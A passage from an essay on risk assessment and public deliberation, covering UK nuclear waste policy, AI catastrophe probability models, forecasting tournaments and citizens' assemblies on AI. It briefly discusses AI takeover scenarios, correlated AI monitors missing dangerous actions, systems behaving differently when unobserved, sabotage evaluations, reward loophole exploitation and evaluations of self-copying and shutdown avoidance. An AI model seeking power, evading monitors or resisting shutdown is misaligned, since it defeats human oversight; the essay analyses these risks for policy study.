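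Specialists then scored 14 versions of storage and burial, and the committee set the weights after considering what the public had said. This was the multi-attribute method that decision analysts had used at landfills and power plants, on a national scale. For the most radioactive waste, the committee also tried weights much closer to those that environmental groups preferred:

| Criterion | Committee's weight (%) | Environmental groups' test (%) |
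|---|---|---|
| Public safety for 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security against theft and attack | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Ease of carrying out the plan | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Noise, traffic and other local nuisance | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Jobs and local economy | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With the committee's weights, every form of deep burial scored better than every form of storage. The environmental groups' test also cut some of the scores for burial, on the grounds that a leaking repository could burden later generations as much as storage would. Deep burial still came first, but underground stores near the existing sites now scored almost as well. The test made the result easier to accept because people who disagreed with the committee could see how much their own values would change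 it.

The specialists' scores were less neutral than the division of labour suggests. Specialists assumed that burial relieves future generations of a burden, and at least one committee member rejected that assumption. CoRWM also admitted that fewer environmental groups joined the specialists' workshops than it had hoped, especially the one on safety, which may have made the experts look more united than they were.

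A more serious limitation was that the calculation stopped after 300 years. The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee control of a store for longer than that, and it could not fairly compare a permanent repository with a store that people would have to keep rebuilding. So the model left out the period in which a repository is most likely to leak, although long-term safety was one of the main reasons for building one. The committee judged long-term safety separately, through expert panels and discussion. Most members were confident that burial would be safe, but one recorded a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated this.

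Leaving those thousands of centuries out of the calculation was probably better than inventing a score for them. But it means that burial's clear lead in the model is no reassurance to anyone whose main worry is a leak in the distant future. In *CoRWM* (2006), the Royal Society welcomed the draft recommendation but hoped the final report would give a more detailed scientific and technical rationale.

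The committee recommended deep burial, with secure storage in the meantime and more research. It could not agree on how much weight to give many citizens' preference for keeping the repository open for up to 300 years so that later generations could change the decision. All the members thought it better to close the repository early. Some wanted to recommend this firmly, while others wanted the communities near a site to have a say, and the committee did not settle the question.

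The government accepted the committee's advice in October 2006, as IEMA's *Radioactive waste disposal plan* (2006) reported. The UK Government's 2008 policy paper, *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely*, invited communities to volunteer, as the committee had proposed. Cumbria's county council withdrew from the search in 2013, although two borough councils wanted to continue. A second search began in 2018, but Lincolnshire's county council withdrew from it in 2025, and the country still has no site. These withdrawals show that agreement on a national policy does not give any particular place a reason to accept the waste. They do not mean that the process failed, because the committee had insisted on a right to withdraw.

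The committee had also warned that its advice covered only waste the country could no longer avoid, and that a decision to create more by building new power stations would need its own public assessment. The government consulted separately on new stations, but in 2008 it cited deep burial as a workable answer for their waste too. Using the solution that people had helped to find for the old waste in this way made it easier to create more.

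### Comparing the three cases

| | Virus research | Asteroids | Nuclear waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A few laboratory infections and no agreed case of a pandemic from such an experiment | Craters, tracked orbits and well-tested physics | Known rates of decay, but no repository old enough to test the predictions |
| Who set the question | The government and its advisory board | NASA and the organizers | The government; the public helped to choose options and criteria |
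| How numbers entered | Specialists argued over a commissioned study | Organizers supplied them as scenarios | Specialists scored options, and citizens influenced the weights |
| What followed | Extra review of some experiments, then a funding ban | NASA made the same choice as most participants, then lost the mission | The government adopted the policy but has no site |

The asteroid forums could treat probabilities as given because astronomers can calculate an orbit and improve the estimate with every observation. A single figure for the probability of a laboratory escape would have misled citizens, because it would have depended on which expert was chosen.

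Citizens could still have used the asteroid method on virus research. An agency could ask them for the highest annual chance of a pandemic they would tolerate for a stated benefit, without claiming to know the real chance. Suppose they chose 1 in a million. Fouchier's estimate meets that limit but Lipsitch and Inglesby's does not, so the next question would be who has the burden of proof, as in Raffensperger's argument about new chemicals. The experiments would stop if laboratories had to show that the risk is below the limit, and continue if critics had to show that it is above. Scientists have no special authority to choose between those rules, and the public would bear the consequences of a mistake.

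None of the three processes gave a voice to most of the people at risk. A virus that escaped in the United States could kill people in every country, but the review was American. The British committee included future generations among its criteria to protect them, but people alive today had to guess what they would want. The committee came closest to asking them through its schools project, in which pupils gave less weight than the citizens' panels did to future burdens and to keeping options open. The committee suggested that the pupils had had less time to think about these issues. That may be right, but the committee had itself given both criteria a high weight, which would incline it to believe this explanation.

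## AI catastrophe models and public deliberations on AI as practised today

There are no records of AI catastrophes, whereas virologists who disagreed about laboratory escapes could argue over records of infected workers. So people who want to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe usually describe how it could happen, break that scenario into steps and judge how likely each step is. Universities and technology companies have also invited members of the public to discuss how people should use AI and who should control it. So far, these discussions and the risk estimates have been largely separate.

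### A chain of six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, made one of the first detailed AI catastrophe models. He circulated it in 2021 and published it as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He asked how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently take control away from humanity. His argument has six premises:

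| Premise | Probability | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | Trends in AI, and judgement about how long they will last |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | Judgement, helped by economic history |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Technical judgement and a few experiments |
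| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Judgement |
| This grows until all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Judgement |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | A value choice |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them:

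0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 1 in 20.

The 40 per cent in the fifth row is the chance that humanity loses power, assuming the world has already built these systems, put them to use and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. Governments in that world might be fighting back hard, which would lower the chance, or the damage might be evidence that the systems are very difficult to stop, which would raise it. It is easy to forget the assumption and wrongly fill in the row with a general opinion about how likely an AI takeover is.

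Small errors also compound in a long chain of premises. If Carlsmith had underestimated the probability of every premise by a tenth, his answer would be 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of what it should be. He tried dividing the argument into three premises instead and again got about 5 per cent, but he doubted that this removed much of the bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. When he used low and high estimates for the six premises, the answer ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his own estimate above 10 per cent. Raising the third premise from 40 to 80 per cent would be enough to do that.

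The last premise depends on what a person values. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other five numbers but thinks a future run by AI has an even chance of being good would get an estimate of 2.7 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate is also not meant to cover catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turned Carlsmith's premises into closely related claims and looked for evidence on each. At the time, there were many documented cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in the goals people had given them, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. A new review could include three more years of experiments and incidents.

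### Methods borrowed from engineering

The nuclear and aerospace industries developed probabilistic risk assessment in the mid-twentieth century to estimate the chance of rare accidents. An engineer lists the ways a plant can fail and calculates the chance of each from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail 1 time in 10,000.

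The same calculation can go badly wrong for AI. Suppose a developer uses two AI monitors to watch a third system, and each monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If both monitors are copies of the same model, they will tend to miss the same actions, so the chance that both miss a given action could be close to 1 in 100. Fouchier's estimate for his virus laboratory had a similar weakness. A more basic difficulty is that the classical method assumes engineers can identify most kinds of failure in advance, according to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

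*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to deal with both problems. Assessors start from the system's features rather than a list of familiar disasters. They consider what it can do, what it knows, what it can access (such as the internet or a bank account) and which parts of society it could affect. They ask how these features might combine, and what harm could come from the system's competence as well as its mistakes. For example, a system that knows a lot about viruses may be fairly harmless until it can also order laboratory supplies.

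The assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They write down their reasons in a workbook and give the risk a band instead of a single probability. The bands can be very wide. If the annual chance of an accident is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and it would kill between 1,000 and 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is anywhere from 0.1 to 100 a year. Reporting that range gives officials less to work with than reporting a single number, but is much less likely to mislead them.

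SaferAI, a French non-profit, aims for more precise numbers. It set out its general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its analysts begin with the harm attackers would do without AI. They break an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and collect data on each step. They then ask how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

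An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected annual loss is

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $50 million.

With help from AI, there might be 120 groups, each making 15 attempts, of which 8 per cent succeed:

120 × 15 × 0.08 × $1 million = $144 million.

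The loss has almost tripled, even though none of the individual numbers has doubled. The analysts are unsure of every number, so they give each one a range and link them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. A computer then draws values from the ranges many times and adds up the harm in each run. The results show how uncertain the total is and which inputs cause most of the uncertainty.

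To estimate the effect of an AI system, the analysts start from its scores on two standard tests of hacking ability (benchmarks). The scores are measured, but how much a system with those scores would help a criminal gang is a matter of opinion, and SaferAI collected opinions from both human specialists and language models. Language models can easily supply hundreds of estimates, but they were trained on much the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

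Hacking is also one of the easier AI risks to model, because modellers can calculate a baseline from the many past attacks. They have no baseline for the kind of takeover that worried Carlsmith.

### Safety cases

Some AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil rigs have long had to give their regulators. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its system cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards would prevent such harm, or that the system would not try to cause harm even if it could. The last claim is the hardest to support, because a system may behave differently in tests than when nobody is checking.

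Researchers worked through a hypothetical safety case against misuse in 2025. The developer pays testers to get past its safeguards and records how much effort they need, and analysts use the results to estimate how many real attackers would succeed. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse the system, 1 in 100 of them gets past the safeguards, and 1 in 1,000 of those causes a disaster that they could not have caused without it. The developer should then expect

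1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 disasters a year,

or one in a century. The tests provide good evidence for only one of the three numbers.

Real safety arguments are often less numerical. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in a way that could later contribute to a catastrophe. The company described that risk in words, as very low but not completely negligible.

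The three methods use data, judgement and values in different places:

| Method | Data | Expert judgement | Value choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted probabilistic risk assessment | Tests of the system and past incidents, where there are any | Which hazards to follow, and which band each belongs in | How to compare different kinds of harm |
| SaferAI's hacking models | Past attacks and benchmark scores | How much a given score would help an attacker | Which harms to count, and in what units |
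| Safety case | Tests of the system and its safeguards | Whether the tests predict what happens in real use | How safe is safe enough |

A safety case needs a tolerability limit, because "safe enough" means nothing without one. The Red Book would have treated the choice of limit as risk management and left it to officials. In AI, the company that wants to release the system usually sets the limit, often without stating it as a number.

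### When forecasters argued with one another

If so much depends on judgement, it matters whether people who disagree can persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Of these, 89 were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or other large risks, and 80 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

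Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organizers next combined the two groups into mixed teams, and finally had each team consider another team's arguments. This arrangement guards against group polarization better than discussion among like-minded people does. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organizers partly rewarded people on the longest questions for predicting others' answers.

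According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of structured argument barely narrowed the gap. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, explains that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill was meant to produce agreement, but in most categories of risk it did not.

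The institute could later check some of the short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the scores that language models went on to achieve:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
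| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Longterm Wiki reports that the averages were 24.6 and 9.7 per cent when the institute included a fourth question, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. But across all 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

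The results for AI are a good reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but they are weaker evidence about extinction. A forecaster who expected high mathematics scores was right about something close to Carlsmith's first premise, but could still be wrong about whether people would keep such systems under control.

Participants may have held to their views because they had dozens of other questions to answer and little time for AI. The institute therefore tried again in 2023 with AI as the only topic. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics work together for eight weeks in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly look for evidence that would settle their dispute. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried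 group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The two groups were much closer about the distant future. For the risk of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in people's wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about how soon AI could do this kind of damage, and about which outcomes count.

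Discussion in these experiments helped participants understand why others disagreed with them. But an agency that convenes forecasters to discuss the probability of AI catastrophe is unlikely to get a single agreed figure.

### What newer panels estimate

The institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would be dead by the end of it. Forecasters answered separately for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

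| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way separates two disagreements that a single number would combine. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid, and let r be the chance that it is rapid. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is then

(1 − r) × 2% + r × 10%.

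Someone who gives rapid progress a 25 per cent chance gets a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, and someone who gives it a 75 per cent chance gets 8 per cent. They could agree completely about how dangerous AI would be with and without rapid progress. By 2030 they will know whether progress was rapid.

The panel sometimes disagreed about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it 62 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. So the public is not always more frightened than the experts, although Breyer's account of risk regulation might suggest that it would be.

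In another recent study, experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI. The threshold for catastrophe was much lower, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable. According to MIT Sloan, the experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody does anything new to prevent them. With practical precautions, the number fell to five, including weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and the concentration of power.

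The researchers warned against combining these figures, because the categories overlap. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10 per cent chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

If all 18 were different names for the same event, it would be 10 per cent. The survey answers do not determine where the correct figure falls between those two.

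Readers who come across several of these numbers may think that the experts disagree even more than they do. Much of the difference is in what they were estimating:

| Source | What counts as a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith | AI permanently takes power from humanity by 2070, and most of the future's value is lost |
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| 2026 panel | AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of people within five years |
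| Study in MIT Sloan | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm |

The 2026 panel's definition requires the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, which is roughly 800 times the number that could qualify a disaster under the last definition. Choosing a threshold is a value choice as well as a technical one. Carlsmith's definition, unlike the panel's, includes a future in which nobody dies but humans no longer decide anything important.

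### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

Most public deliberations on AI have been about more ordinary matters than catastrophe. The fullest recent record is the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), which describes an assembly the Swiss university centre held over four days in November 2025.

The national statistics office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend. The organizers drew 40 members by a weighted lottery that brought the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political views. The weighting partly corrected for differences in who volunteered. People with degrees made up 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 38 per cent of the assembly.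 But the lottery could not include the people who ignored the letter, who were about nine in ten of those who received it.

On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works, and the data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of parliament talked about regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. After more hearings, the participants worked in groups to decide which issues mattered most. They reduced eight clusters of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans and an independent body to audit AI.

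The members rated the process highly, including 9.8 out of 11 for the EPFL team's neutrality. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the beginning. The organizers did not report a control group, so some of that change could have come from spending four days with people who work on AI. In one proposal, the members also asked for long-term research funding and named EPFL as a possible recipient. This may be good advice, but it would be more convincing if EPFL had not organized the assembly.

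In a questionnaire before the assembly, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59 per cent who were that concerned about job losses. Jobs became one of the assembly's five issues, but loss of control appears only in the preamble to the proposals, where members asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

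This may be because the briefing concentrated on other subjects, or because members preferred problems that the Swiss government could do something about. Members may also have decided, after learning more, that loss of control was a less serious danger than they had thought. It is unclear from the record which explanation is right, but an assembly's agenda clearly depends on more than the concerns its members arrive with.

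The assembly's influence on policy is uncertain. The organizers called its proposals a basis for further academic, political and institutional discussion, and their report does not mention any promise by the authorities to respond.

### Deliberative polls

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls on AI. Participants answer a questionnaire before and after the discussions, and the lab often gives the same questions to a control group that does not take part. If support for a rule rises by 12 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group, the discussions probably account for about 8 of the 12 points, and the other 4 might have come from the news.

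In November 2025 the lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks for a user. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash supported the forum. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* describes the samples as nationally representative and says that academics and civil society groups checked the briefing material for balance. Some of them also answered participants' questions.

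Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. During the discussions they became more open to the riskier uses, provided there were safeguards such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about cultural norms over agents that guess. These findings are useful to product designers, but the guiding questions shaped what was discussed. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists them as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants who wanted to discuss whether companies should build highly autonomous agents at all would have had to raise that question themselves, much as the residents of East Liverpool did with incineration.

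Meta wrote that the forum had helped it understand what people expect, but named no product or policy it had changed as a result. The forum may still have led to changes, since companies rarely explain what led to their product decisions. It is also hard to tell what changed because of the earlier forums that Stanford ran with Meta. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes one of these, on chatbots, which involved 1,545 people in four countries.

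*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. They considered what rights consumers should have and who should be legally responsible when a system treats someone unfairly. The control groups had 273 and 67 members.

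The Colorado sample of 52 people was small for this purpose. A result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 for the national sample. A legislator therefore could not tell a clear majority from a clear minority in the Colorado results. But the poll asked about provisions that legislators could keep, amend or drop, and in that respect it was more useful than a general discussion of whether AI is good or bad.

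### Whether anyone has asked for a tolerability limit

The published accounts of these exercises do not mention any organizer showing participants an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe or asking them to set a tolerability limit. No such deliberation has turned up elsewhere, though a small or recent one could easily have gone unnoticed.

The Public Assembly on High Risk AI brought 40 randomly selected residents together online for eight days. George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI* describes it as the first national deliberation on AI in the United States. Despite its name, the assembly discussed risk assessment for AI systems used in government administration, health, internet search and face recognition, rather than AI catastrophe.

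The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* came closer. The project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public which AI risks mattered most to them and gave each type of concern a priority score. OpenAI agreed in advance to be a "committed audience", and the report includes its response. The National Academies had recommended this kind of advance commitment, which most of the other exercises lacked. But a ranking does not show what probability of each harm people would accept. Someone could rank loss of control first and still accept a 5 per cent chance of it, while someone else could rank it last and reject a 1 in a million chance.

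*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports an Australian survey of 933 people that asked about tolerability limits but involved no deliberation. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. About half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives, so the median respondent's tolerability limit for those benefits was about 1 per cent.

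This answers a question that assemblies have not asked. It shows that people can respond to a stated probability and benefit, much as participants in NASA's asteroid forums did. But the respondents could not question an expert or hear a counterargument. Someone who has never thought about the difference between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent may mean little more by their answer than that catastrophe sounds terrible. Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment with electric shocks gives reason to suspect this.

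The survey's headline comparison is less reliable. Noetel wrote that 94 per cent of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year, and that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. The multiple depends heavily on how many people would die. Take the lowest of the forecasts he cites, a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100, and suppose that it kills a tenth of 8 billion people. Spread over 75 years, the expected number of deaths is

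0.02 × 800,000,000 ÷ 75 ≈ 213,000 a year,

about 1,400 times the figure for aviation. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the multiple would be about 14,000. It is also doubtful that people who want AI to be as safe as flying had the end of civilisation in mind, since many of them may have been thinking of a chatbot or a self-driving car.

There may soon be a better opportunity in Ireland. On 9 June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from one of the governing parties. Ireland has used such assemblies to prepare for referendums on abortion and other constitutional questions, so its politicians are used to responding to their recommendations. The proposed assembly would also cover digitalisation and technology in general, and the press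 release emphasises education, health care and public services. If the assembly goes ahead, its organizers will have to decide whether members spend any time on catastrophic risk and whether to show them the forecasters' numbers.

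## Whether joining AI catastrophe models to public deliberation would help or blur both

If the organizers of an Irish assembly did show members the forecasters' numbers, two things could go wrong.

Experts could adjust their risk estimates to get the decision they want. Suppose an assembly says it will not accept a risk of catastrophe above 0.05 per cent from a new AI system. An expert privately estimates the risk at 0.08 per cent but wants the company to release the system. She knows her estimate is rough and that 0.04 per cent is almost as defensible, so she submits 0.04. The published figure then reflects what she wants to happen as well as what she believes, even though nobody voted on the risk. The 1996 National Academies committee accepted that it was legitimate to worry that its own proposal might "allow nonscientific concerns to impinge improperly on scientific decisions".

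Weak numbers could also dominate the discussion. If a facilitator writes "5 per cent by 2050" on the board, members have something definite to argue about and may spend the afternoon on whether it should be 3 or 8. Someone who came to ask why a few companies should make this choice at all has to recast the question as a case for changing the number, or drop it. This can happen even when every expert is scrupulous. Residents near the East Liverpool incinerator had the same difficulty with an estimate based on much better data.

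### The case for asking the public

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, made the best-known argument for a larger public role in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that their field's most influential approach mixed the study of how humanity might end with a moral view about why that would be bad, and that this view did not represent humanity as a whole. They wanted researchers to separate the two, borrow more from mainstream risk assessment, bring a wider range of people into the field and make its policy recommendations more democratic. A moral view can enter a risk estimate, as it does in the last of Carlsmith's six premises.

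The physicist Adrian Kent had raised a similar problem in 2000, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Some people feared that a new particle collider might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to show that the chance was below 2 in 100 million, and found this reassuring. Kent multiplied it by the world's population:

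0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

The estimate that an experiment would kill no more than 120 people on average was an upper limit, not a best guess, and other physicists had theoretical reasons to think there was no danger at all. But few people would find that estimate reassuring. Kent objected that the people running the experiments chose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists then decided how much risk was acceptable by their own standards, which might match neither public opinion nor the views of risk specialists.

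AI companies now have even more control, because they judge their own systems. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it would respond whenever it found that going ahead posed an "unacceptable safety risk", if necessary by slowing or stopping development, but the company itself decides which risks are unacceptable.

These arguments support giving the public a say in what counts as a catastrophe and how much risk to tolerate. They give much less reason to think that public involvement would make the estimates more accurate. Experts from other disciplines might notice a danger that computer scientists had missed, but consulting them is different from asking 40 randomly chosen citizens. No national assembly can fully meet the democratic argument either. Ireland, for example, has fewer than one in a thousand of the people an AI system could affect.

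### The case for limits that experts help to set

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung looked at how other industries set limits. They noted that AI companies had mostly used capability thresholds, which are defined by what a system can do. For example, a system reaches the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A risk threshold would state how much harm is too much, such as an increase of more than a given number of percentage points in the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage.

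A company can test for a capability much more easily than it can estimate a risk. But a risk threshold is closer to what people care about, since a capable system may be fairly safe if only careful people can use it. Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk. Under their proposal, then, experts would do most of the work of turning a limit into tests, but companies would not set the limit permanently.

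Other fields have had such limits for years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, cites the US Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines on tolerable risk for dams. But dams have failed often enough for engineers to check their risk estimates against experience. The idea of a limit is easier to apply to AI than the methods engineers use to show that a dam meets one.

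There is still a good practical case for letting specialists propose the limit, because they can compare it with limits for other hazards and are used to distinguishing 0.1 from 0.01 per cent. But most people who know a particular AI system well work for the company that wants to release it.

### The case that the numbers are too unreliable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would keep these probabilities out of policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a probability can be estimated from past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes, from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path, or from personal judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no such theory, which leaves only judgement. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates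 are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by today's AI would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would provide no information about the future systems that people worry about.

Forecasters with a good record might seem to have better judgement than other people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the record says little about rare events. A common method, the Brier score, penalizes a forecaster by the square of the error. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.01 per cent and she says 1 per cent. On average, this costs her

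(0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0001.

If she says 60 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent, it costs her

(0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01,

which is 100 times as much. She could overestimate every rare disaster a hundredfold and still have an excellent record. She could also say 0.01 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent and lose the same small amount, so the argument is as much a warning about reassuring forecasts as about alarming ones.

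Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to choose policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. This is good advice about security, monitoring and reporting accidents, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether a company may release a powerful system. An official who approves the release has judged the risk low enough, and that judgement is harder to challenge if it isn't written down.

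Uncertainty about the danger of AI also weakens the case against strict curbs. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such curbs were unnecessary and would probably increase the danger, but it is hard to be confident in that argument if nobody can estimate the danger.

An assembly could use a catastrophe model without its probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) diagrams the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, in order to find measures that would interrupt them. Assembly members could discuss such a diagram and ask who is responsible for each step. Leaving out the probabilities would largely keep weak estimates from dominating the discussion, but the diagram would not show how much safety is enough.

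### When the experts' disagreement matters

Consider an invented case in which three experts estimate the chance that releasing an AI system will cause a catastrophe. Their answers are 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. Whether this hundredfold disagreement matters depends on the tolerability limit:

| Limit | 0.01% estimate | 0.1% estimate | 1% estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Too high | Too high | Too high | Refuse |
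| 0.05% | Acceptable | Too high | Too high | Depends on whom one believes |
| 2% | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Allow |

The experts' disagreement affects the decision if the limit is 0.05 per cent, but not if it is 0.001 or 2 per cent. With a limit of 0.05 per cent, an agency would benefit most from research into why the first expert is so much more optimistic than the other two. Finding out whether the risk is 0.1 or 1 per cent would waste money, since both are over the limit. The National Academies committee recommended this kind of value-of-information reasoning.

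The agency also needs a rule for what to do when the experts disagree. The ordinary average of the three figures is 0.37 per cent, but their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.1 per cent. If the limit were 0.2 per cent, the agency would forbid the release using the first average and allow it using the second. Bates, whose best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 per cent, argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. There are technical arguments for each kind of average, but the ordinary one gives much more weight to the most worried expert, so choosing between them is partly a choice about how cautious to be. The agency could avoid averages by allowing a release only if all, or most, of the experts put the risk below the limit.

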